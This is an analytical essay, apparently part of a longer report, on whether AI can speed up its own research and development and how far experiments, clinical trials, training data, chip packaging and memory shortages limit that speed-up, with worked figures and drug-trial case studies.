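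In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed all the experiments. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

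In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that work at this level grew from under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February to 26 per cent in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

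Outsiders can't check these figures because Anthropic compiled them from its own work records, including Slack messages, and published only the totals. It sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by staff time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

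The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because the tasks AI leads still take time and need supervision.

Anthropic is much more cautious about the pace of progress as a whole. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes the company's estimate that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about fortyfold if staff are four times as productive. The post is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough.

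Amdahl's law makes this disagreement look smaller. Suppose AI development alternates between labour and everything else, such as waiting for computers. Doubling the pace of progress then takes a fortyfold labour speed-up if labour accounts for 51 per cent of the time, but only a fivefold speed-up if it accounts for 62.5 per cent. A modest disagreement about labour's share of the time thus becomes an eightfold disagreement about the speed-up required. On either assumption, if all labour really were four times as fast, progress would already be 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, which is one more reason to suspect that the staff estimates are too high.

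Outside measurements show that AI progress has accelerated, but the timing doesn't fit the loop very well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes came before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, when AI wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Epoch AI notes that the change in the ECI roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. A further acceleration that growth in staff and computers could not explain would be evidence for the loop.

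### More tasks and more workers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, Tadepalli (2026) finds the question closer to balanced. Most models of AI research count researchers in interchangeable units, so enough first-year students could always outdo one exceptional scientist. Tadepalli considers that implausible and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a given computer can do on those tasks.

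Both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, as if a fixed workforce kept taking on new duties. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

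capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The lower σ is, the faster the human-only share has to shrink.

Tadepalli combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research inputs, represented by staff numbers at leading laboratories, have grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, the rates are 0.92 and 0.86. The efficiency return is their ratio, 1.07, which is just above the threshold.

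Estimating the capability return requires a longer chain of assumptions. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than some limit and none longer, and that the limit grows with the time horizon. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If half the work needs people today, 20 per cent would need them after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. He puts the capability return at 3.45, counting only the part of this growth that comes from better software.

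The spread of task lengths comes from 96 test tasks, not from a laboratory's own work, so this result may be less secure than it looks. Tasks that are long because they require judgement about an unclear goal may be harder to automate than long programming exercises.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulations. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the result reflects the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. The conditions never held in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and held in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

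The two papers' findings, 49 per cent and "not yet", are closer than they might seem. Cunningham and colleagues compare recent gains in research effort with what the loop needs now. Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued indefinitely. Those trends could lead to acceleration even if AI contributes too little today. Both results depend largely on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, a rate that the laboratories could measure but mostly don't publish.

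### Whether experiments hold AI research back

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Those researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and laboratories spend heavily on this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the final training of its products used 10 per cent. If thinking and experiments are complements, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers would soon have to wait to run their experiments.

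Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff, or how easily one can replace the other, with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so they could base the estimate on how far each firm shifted from staff to computers.

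Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted experiments. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that researchers and computers replace each other easily. When they counted how many experiments a firm could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

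If researchers and computers are substitutes, algorithmic progress could explode as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, it could explode only if *s* alone exceeds 1. An *s* that high would make progress explode even with a fixed human staff and no AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which count is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent estimate, although the two may distinguish research from training differently. Whitfill and Wu admit that the assumption also nearly fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. The second result depends on that number.

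Better thinking could ease the shortage by making small experiments more informative. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-sized result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-sized test. Human researchers already rely on this method, so AI would ease the shortage this way only if it were better than people at predicting full-sized results from small tests.

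AI might not speed up its own improvement, because some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the computing used for training, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the quality of the algorithms, *A*. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it again to 20 adds nothing. If *T* also rises to 20, capability jumps to 400. If AI worked this way, a burst of much better algorithms would not have its full effect until more computers were available, and their supply depends on factories and power stations.

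They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because their computing power kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers with a fixed number of computers would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Growth spurts

A feedback loop that is strong enough today may weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show that this can produce "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component until another limits the whole. Their account is the closest formal match to the hurdle-race model so far.

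Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, then overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

At first, process 1 uses 20 units of computing and process 2 uses 80, so training uses 100. AI can improve only process 2. In this example, *s* is 0.5 for process 2, and *d* × *c* is 1. The last two columns of the table show the total elasticity for process 2 and for training as a whole. Progress speeds up where the value is above 1.

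| Cost of process 2 | Total cost | Overall gain from a 1% gain in process 2 | Elasticity, process 2 | Elasticity, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.80% | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.67% | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.20% | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Progress accelerates at first, both in process 2 and in training as a whole. Training as a whole stops accelerating once the cost of process 2 has fallen from 80 to 60, because each further gain matters less to the total. Process 2 keeps accelerating until its cost reaches 20. Between those two points, engineers working on process 2 would see faster and faster progress while the growth of overall efficiency was already slowing. The total cost of training can never fall below 20, however far the cost of process 2 falls.

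Suppose AI learns to improve process 1 when the costs are 20 and 5. Process 1 then makes up 80 per cent of the total, just as process 2 did at the start, and a new spurt begins under the same assumptions. The formula doesn't determine how long the pause between spurts lasts. There may be no pause if AI can work on both processes from the start, but the pause could be long if process 1 needs a skill that AI lacks.

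A spurt can also end because a component is nearly as good as it can be. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. Anthropic's exercise, with its 52-fold speed-up, is an example of the first kind of task.

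METR tried a similar task on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers were already competing to train faster. Judging by interviews with contributors, human work cost roughly $2,500 for each one per cent of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that agents quickly find the easy gains and then need something else. It is also a useful check on the 52-fold figure, which came from code with more inefficiency to remove.

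As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The self-improvement loop requires AI to get better only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, as distinct from the broad capabilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while AI's usefulness in hospitals or on building sites grew at its old pace.

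Broad capability accelerates only if the effect of better algorithms on it doesn't weaken too much. Suppose the total elasticity of the loop is 1.2, but each one per cent improvement in algorithms weakens the effect of further improvements on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. The relevant sum is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so broad capability doesn't accelerate even though algorithms do. This could happen if practical skills depended on data that better algorithms can't supply.

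A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer. AI might quickly solve many mathematical problems and produce promising designs for new materials, while messier fields progress slowly. People who judged AI's progress by its test scores would then expect the next bottleneck outside the laboratory to be overcome sooner than it would be.

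The separation isn't complete. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system working only to raise its scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. Anthropic's staff poll and code counts can't show whether an acceleration is narrow or broad, because they come from a company whose main work is programming and AI research.

### How long an acceleration could last

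If total elasticity stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite at a definite date. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They add that in finite systems, friction usually slows growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity.

Rising difficulty and complementary inputs both support this objection. An elasticity measured over the past two years may not hold later, and growth spurts show how it could fall as soon as AI has finished the easy part of the job.

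The objection works well against predictions of infinite progress but less well against predictions of a large, temporary acceleration. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling took one year.

| Total elasticity | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 5.8 years |

With an elasticity of 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about 7.7 years, which won't happen. But if friction set in only after ten doublings, efficiency would still reach that point more than four years sooner than with steady growth, and more than fourteen years sooner than with fading growth. Progress could therefore be very rapid over a decade even though efficiency never becomes infinite.

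A critic can answer that a constant elasticity over ten doublings is a strong assumption. Anthropic responds to such doubts by saying that every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, with no bend so far. This is weak reassurance, because an S-curve could look the same at this stage. The company accepts that its trends may turn out to be S-curves, and that getting past a bend might take a new idea on the scale of the transformer.

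Forecasters have generally thought a sharp acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) gave 8 per cent. They made these forecasts before the 2026 measurements. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, because a system could do this without setting off an acceleration if each successor took more work to build than the one before.

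## Experiments and clinical trials

The decisive experiments in medicine must be done in patients, while those in much of AI research can run on a computer. Software can propose a drug quickly, but researchers can only learn whether it helps by waiting to see how patients' illnesses progress.

### The minimum set by waiting

When thinking and waiting follow one another, a simple formula gives the length of an interval:

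time to clear a bottleneck = (thinking time ÷ AI speed-up) + waiting time

Suppose a bottleneck would take ten years to clear without AI, with six years spent thinking and four waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the total is 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Amdahl's law implies that the total can't fall below four years, however fast the thinking becomes.

| Speed-up of thinking | Years to clear the bottleneck | Share of that time spent waiting |
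|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 40% |
| 2 times | 7 | 57% |
| 10 times | 4.6 | 87% |
| 100 times | 4.06 | 99% |
| unlimited | 4 | 100% |

The first tenfold speed-up in thinking saves 5.4 years, and the second saves about six and a half months. After the first, cutting one year of waiting would save more time than making the thinking instantaneous.

The waiting time equals the number of experimental rounds multiplied by the length of each round. If the four years consist of four one-year experiments in a row, halving both the number of rounds and the length of each would cut the wait to one year.

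The formula describes one attempt, and most attempts in medicine fail. According to the review *AI-Driven Drug Discovery*, regulators eventually approve about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials. If a company tried one drug at a time and each attempt took ten years, it would wait 100 years on average for a success. Shortening each attempt to 4.6 years would reduce the average wait to 46 years, and doubling the success rate instead would reduce it to 50. Real companies wait far less because they run several projects at once and drop many failures early. But speeding up attempts and raising the success rate are separate gains, so each needs its own evidence.

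### From a protein's shape to a candidate drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists. Before AlphaFold, they usually had to grow crystals of the protein and study them with X-rays, which could take months or years and often failed. Laboratories around the world had worked out about 170,000 structures by 2020. That year AlphaFold 2, which predicts a structure in minutes or hours, matched the accuracy of experiments for many of the proteins in a blind prediction contest.

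AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, a post on a personal blog (Dubach, 2026), reports that a newer system, IsoDDE, scored 50 per cent on the hardest test of such predictions, compared with 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

AI has therefore made finding a protein's structure thousands of times faster, but this step was only a small part of the work, and for some drugs the speedup saves no time. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a usually fatal disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, an AI-focused drug discovery company, developed it to block a protein called TNIK. The designers used crystal structures of TNIK that other scientists had already published (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets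 fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*). The company's software even considered whether a crystal structure was available when it ranked possible targets. Predicted structures should help most with the proteins that such a filter would have ruled out for lacking one.

To choose the target, the software analysed molecular data from patients' tissue along with scientific papers, grant applications and records of clinical trials. TNIK came first in the ranking, though nobody had studied it as a target for IPF. The developers had tested their method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which proteins drug companies would take up afterwards. Success in that test shows that the software can predict the industry's interests, but not that blocking the proteins it picks makes patients better. Ren and colleagues point out that a badly chosen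 target often leads to failure years later, in Phase II trials.

Another program then generated molecules to fit TNIK, and chemists made and tested a selection of them. The early ones bound tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver extracts broke them down too fast, so the team improved them in further rounds. Even this stage involved some waiting for laboratory work.

Ren and colleagues put the time from target discovery to a chosen candidate at roughly 18 months. The usual figure is four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so this stage went about three times as fast. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine claims a similar gain across its other projects, with an average of 13 months from project start to candidate, against an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years.

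| Stage | Usual time | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a protein's shape | months to years | minutes to hours |
| Target to candidate molecule | 4–5 years | about 18 months (rentosertib) |
| Start of project to first human trial | 3–6 years | about 30 months (rentosertib) |
| Phases I to III | 10.8 years on average (cancer drugs) | no clear reduction yet |

AI shortened the time to the first human trial by six months to three and a half years, compared with the usual time given in the review *AI in Drug Discovery*. The saving is uncertain because the company supplied its own times, which were compared with an industry range, and nobody ran a matching project without AI.

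### The years in human trials

Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for the first signs that it works in patients, and Phase III trials try to confirm this in a larger group. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the 10.8-year average for cancer drugs and reports that fewer than 5 per cent of them get through all three phases.

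Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021. Its Phase IIa trial, an early form of Phase II, ran from June 2023 to August 2024, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in Phase III on 9 September 2026. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions". Approval would then come in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after the first human trial and about eleven years after the project began.

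If the work before the first trial had taken the usual three to six years, the total would have been roughly 11.5 to 14.5 years. On these figures, AI has shortened the whole process by 4 to 24 per cent. Instant discovery would have saved only another two and a half years.

Much of the time in trials depends little on the speed of biology. Patients in the Phase IIa trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 14 months because the doctors needed nine months to enrol 71 people at 22 sites. Another 25 months passed between the last patient's final visit and the first dose in Phase III. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the new trial aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China. At the earlier rate per site, enrolment would take about 19 months.

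Adding sites, or using software to find suitable patients in hospital records, could shorten enrolment. The 52-week treatment period is harder to shorten because the main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year.

### The latest clinical results

The two most advanced drugs that people describe as designed by AI are rentosertib and zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda.

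| Drug and phase | Design | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, Phase IIa | Three doses against placebo, 12 weeks | 71 | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml at the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
| Rentosertib, Phase III | One dose against placebo, 52 weeks | 320 planned | Under way |
| Zasocitinib, Phase III | Against placebo and an older pill, 52 weeks | 693 | Clear or almost clear skin at week 16: 71%, against 11% on placebo and 32% on the older pill |
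| Zasocitinib, Phase III | The same comparison, 60 weeks | 1,108 | 69%, against 13% and 30% |

The rentosertib result is encouraging but weak. The trial's randomised, double-blind design was sound, but its main purpose was to test safety, and only 18 patients took the 60 mg dose that did best. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their gain was 11 to 186 ml, while the interval for the 17 placebo patients ran from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml. Combining the two results gives a difference of about 119 ml, with a rough interval of −11 to 248 ml, so chance could still explain it.

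The measurements were also noisy. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 ml between the screening visit and the start of treatment, about six times the average gain at the best dose. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive". Insilico began a similar trial in the United States, with 60 patients planned, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The results of that trial should help show whether the gain was real.

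The evidence for zasocitinib is far stronger. The figures in the table come from HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), a report on a dermatology conference. In a separate trial, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14 per cent on Sotyktu, a pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide whether to approve zasocitinib by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

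An approval would still provide little evidence about AI's ability to choose targets. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI, but the drug blocks the same protein, TYK2, as Sotyktu, which has been on the market since 2022. Zasocitinib's designers made a better molecule for a target that others had already shown to work. Whether it would count as the first approved AI drug depends partly on how "AI drug" is defined. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey, notes that the FDA's records don't show whether a company used AI.

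Other AI drugs have done worse. The American company Recursion dropped three programmes in May 2025, including REC-994, whose trials had shown limited benefit. Another of its drugs, REC-4881, did better, reducing the burden of intestinal polyps by 43 to 53 per cent in a Phase II trial for an inherited condition. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, appeared safe in Phase I, but its developers didn't take it further. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites this as a sign that fast discovery doesn't guarantee further progress.

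### Success rates by phase

The most widely cited count of successes is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts used to calculate the percentages. The table adds 95 per cent intervals, which are wide because the samples are small.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% interval | Historical rate |
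|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | about 40% |
| III | no track record | | |

The Phase I rate is probably better than the historical one. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, plausibly explains the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well. Phase II tests the idea that acting on a particular target will help patients. AI has not clearly improved those ideas, but with only ten results, the true Phase II rate could be much higher or lower than the historical one.

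AI drugs may pass Phase I more often because their developers choose easier projects. Bender and colleagues, whom the cancer review cites, note that most AI projects involve well-understood biology and chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. Such projects will pass Phase I more often with or without AI. To separate the effect of project choice from the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare AI drugs with ordinary drugs aimed at the same targets.

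If the advantage is real, and Phase I success rises from 50 to 88 per cent while success rates in the later phases stay the same, the overall success rate would rise from 10 to about 17.5 per cent, or from one approval per ten drugs to about one per six. Boston Consulting Group, using the same data, called the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket, assuming that Phase III success stays at its usual rate.

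These figures describe older AI systems, since the count stops at the end of 2023 and rentosertib's project began around 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Today's systems might choose targets much better, but a project that starts now and moves at rentosertib's pace won't have Phase II results until about 2031. Slow trials therefore delay both new drugs and the evidence about whether AI is improving them.

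### Amodei's argument about returns to intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei treats intelligence as one input among several, limited by how long things take in the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold back even a very capable AI at first, but thinks it would eventually find ways around most of them, except the laws of physics.

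Dario Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. It would plan experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out, as well as analyse data. The record of today's drug-design software is therefore only a partial test of his forecast.

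Amodei argues that major discoveries, which come about once a year and are usually new tools such as gene editors or microscopes, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make several of them and because many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general.

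The CRISPR case is good evidence that some intervals contain a lot of thinking time, but weaker evidence about how much of that time AI would remove, because CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight. A researcher in the 1980s would have had to choose it from among bacterial curiosities that seemed equally promising but led nowhere, and nobody keeps a list of those. An AI with time to examine them all might do better, but some of the checking would take place in a laboratory.

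Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent because millions of AI researchers could work on many problems in parallel, but each problem would still need a certain number of experiments in sequence. If every hurdle in a chain involves four years of waiting, only two fit in a decade. Amodei expects most of the major discoveries to be independent, so that few such chains would delay the rest.

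### Ways around the wait

**Parallel work.** If each drug has a 10 per cent chance of success, a company that tests ten at once has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and a company that tests 22 has a 90 per cent chance. Testing in parallel doesn't make any trial shorter, but the company doesn't have to start again after each failure. Companies are already doing this on a small scale. *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports the thirteenth programme from Insilico Medicine's AI pipeline to receive permission for human trials.

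This arithmetic assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently, but some may not. The thirteenth programme is an inhaled version of rentosertib, so if blocking TNIK turns out not to help patients, the pill and the inhaler will both fail. Trials also compete for patients, doctors and money, which AI can't multiply the way it multiplies researchers. If there were ten times as many candidate drugs, the number of people with IPF willing to join a trial would not rise to match.

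**Drugs with large effects.** Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so a drug that works half as well needs four times as many patients. Trials can go much faster when a treatment works very well. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which gained approval in nine months. The pandemic also sped up those trials, because infections were so common that there were soon enough cases to compare.

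Zasocitinib is a fairer test, because its effect is large and psoriasis is an ordinary chronic disease. With 71 per cent of patients improving, against 11 per cent on placebo, about a dozen patients in each group would usually have been enough to show that the drug works, and the main results were in by week 16. Takeda nevertheless enrolled 1,801 patients in the two trials and followed them for a year or more. Doctors also need to know whether the benefit lasts and whether the drug is safe. However well a drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand.

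If cells in a dish, animals or simulations predicted human results more accurately, companies could drop bad ideas before trials begin and run fewer rounds of trials. This could be the most valuable improvement, since it would raise the success rate in Phase II, where many drugs fail. So far there is little evidence for it. IsoDDE's scores suggest that simulations of a single molecule and a single protein are getting much better, but a drug can fit its protein perfectly and still fail to help a patient. Rentosertib reduced scarring in mice and rats, but its developers still need a year-long trial to find out whether it works in people. The best sign of progress would be a clear rise in Phase II success among drugs chosen with newer methods.

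**Surrogate measures.** A surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a result that takes longer to observe. Lung capacity already does this for survival in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Amodei thinks surrogates matter most for ageing, because a trial that waited to see whether people lived longer would take decades. He guesses that the most important need is a marker of ageing that stays reliable when people design drugs to improve it.

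According to Insilico Medicine, a 2026 study in *Nature Biotechnology* found that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from molecules in the body. This looks like the kind of quick result that Amodei hopes for. But Insilico also says that it used ageing clocks in its search for targets, and that TNIK is one of the genes most informative about age in published clocks. A drug aimed at such a gene might lower the clocks' estimates without slowing ageing itself.

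To rule that out, researchers would have to follow treated people long enough to see whether those whose clocks slowed stayed healthy longer or lived longer. Later trials could then rely on the clocks and finish in months. The first study would still have to wait for people to age, which could take decades if the participants were 60 when it began.

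## Data, chips and electric power

AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but someone has to build, house and power those computers. The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year for roughly a decade. Since 2022, companies trying to keep up that pace have faced possible or actual shortages of training text, chip packaging, memory and electricity. These shortages are recent and well documented, so the record can show whether they came one at a time and whether AI helped to relieve them.

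### Training text

Language models learn from text. In October 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI warned that developers would probably use up the world's high-quality text before 2026.

Later estimates pushed back the date when developers would run out of text. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, more than 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times as much text would support about 900 times as much computing. If the computing used for training grew fourfold a year, the text would last about five years.

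Developers eased the data shortage mainly by relying less on existing text. A model can write many solutions to a programming problem, test them and keep those that pass as new training material. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

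A partial way around the data limit appeared about two years after the first warning. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems may overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly" by generating data through their actions in simulations and in the real world. Bengio and colleagues still list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Self-generated data works best when a computer can check the answer, so the shortage may last longer in fields where only an expert can judge it.

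Epoch AI estimated that generating data could take about as much computing power as training, which would double the total. Developers were therefore easing a shortage of text partly by using more chips, which were already scarce.

### Processors and packaging

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that AI processors were in short supply because of limited capacity for packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of memory on a shared base. He expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months.

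Epoch AI's figures support his diagnosis. TSMC could make far more processors than it could package. Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI processor at the time, and the two million that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would have used only about 5 per cent of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

TSMC responded by adding packaging lines. It could package about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month in December 2023, and it planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. It then planned to expand by 60 per cent a year through 2026. The company already knew how to do this work, so it mostly needed money, equipment from many suppliers and trained staff.

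The expansion eased the chip shortage but did not end it. Modern Power Systems, reporting on a 2026 study by the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists advanced chips among the items still in short supply.

### Memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024, while packaging was still scarce, the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for that year and nearly all for 2025.

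Manufacturers quickly increased the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by switching production from ordinary memory. This helped AI companies but hurt firms that make phones, computers and game consoles. According to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, the contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

Manufacturers need new factories to relieve the shortage for both groups of customers. Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* quotes Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, as saying in March 2026 that extra wafer capacity takes "at least four to five years". He expected supply to fall more than 20 per cent short through 2030. Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026) reports that the company repeated in October that the shortage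 could last through 2030. One of its new factories, a $13 billion plant, will not start production until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

Others forecast a shorter shortage. Samsung expects it to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). The bank UBS expects ordinary memory to remain short until at least the second quarter of 2028 (Yang and Li, 2026, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*).

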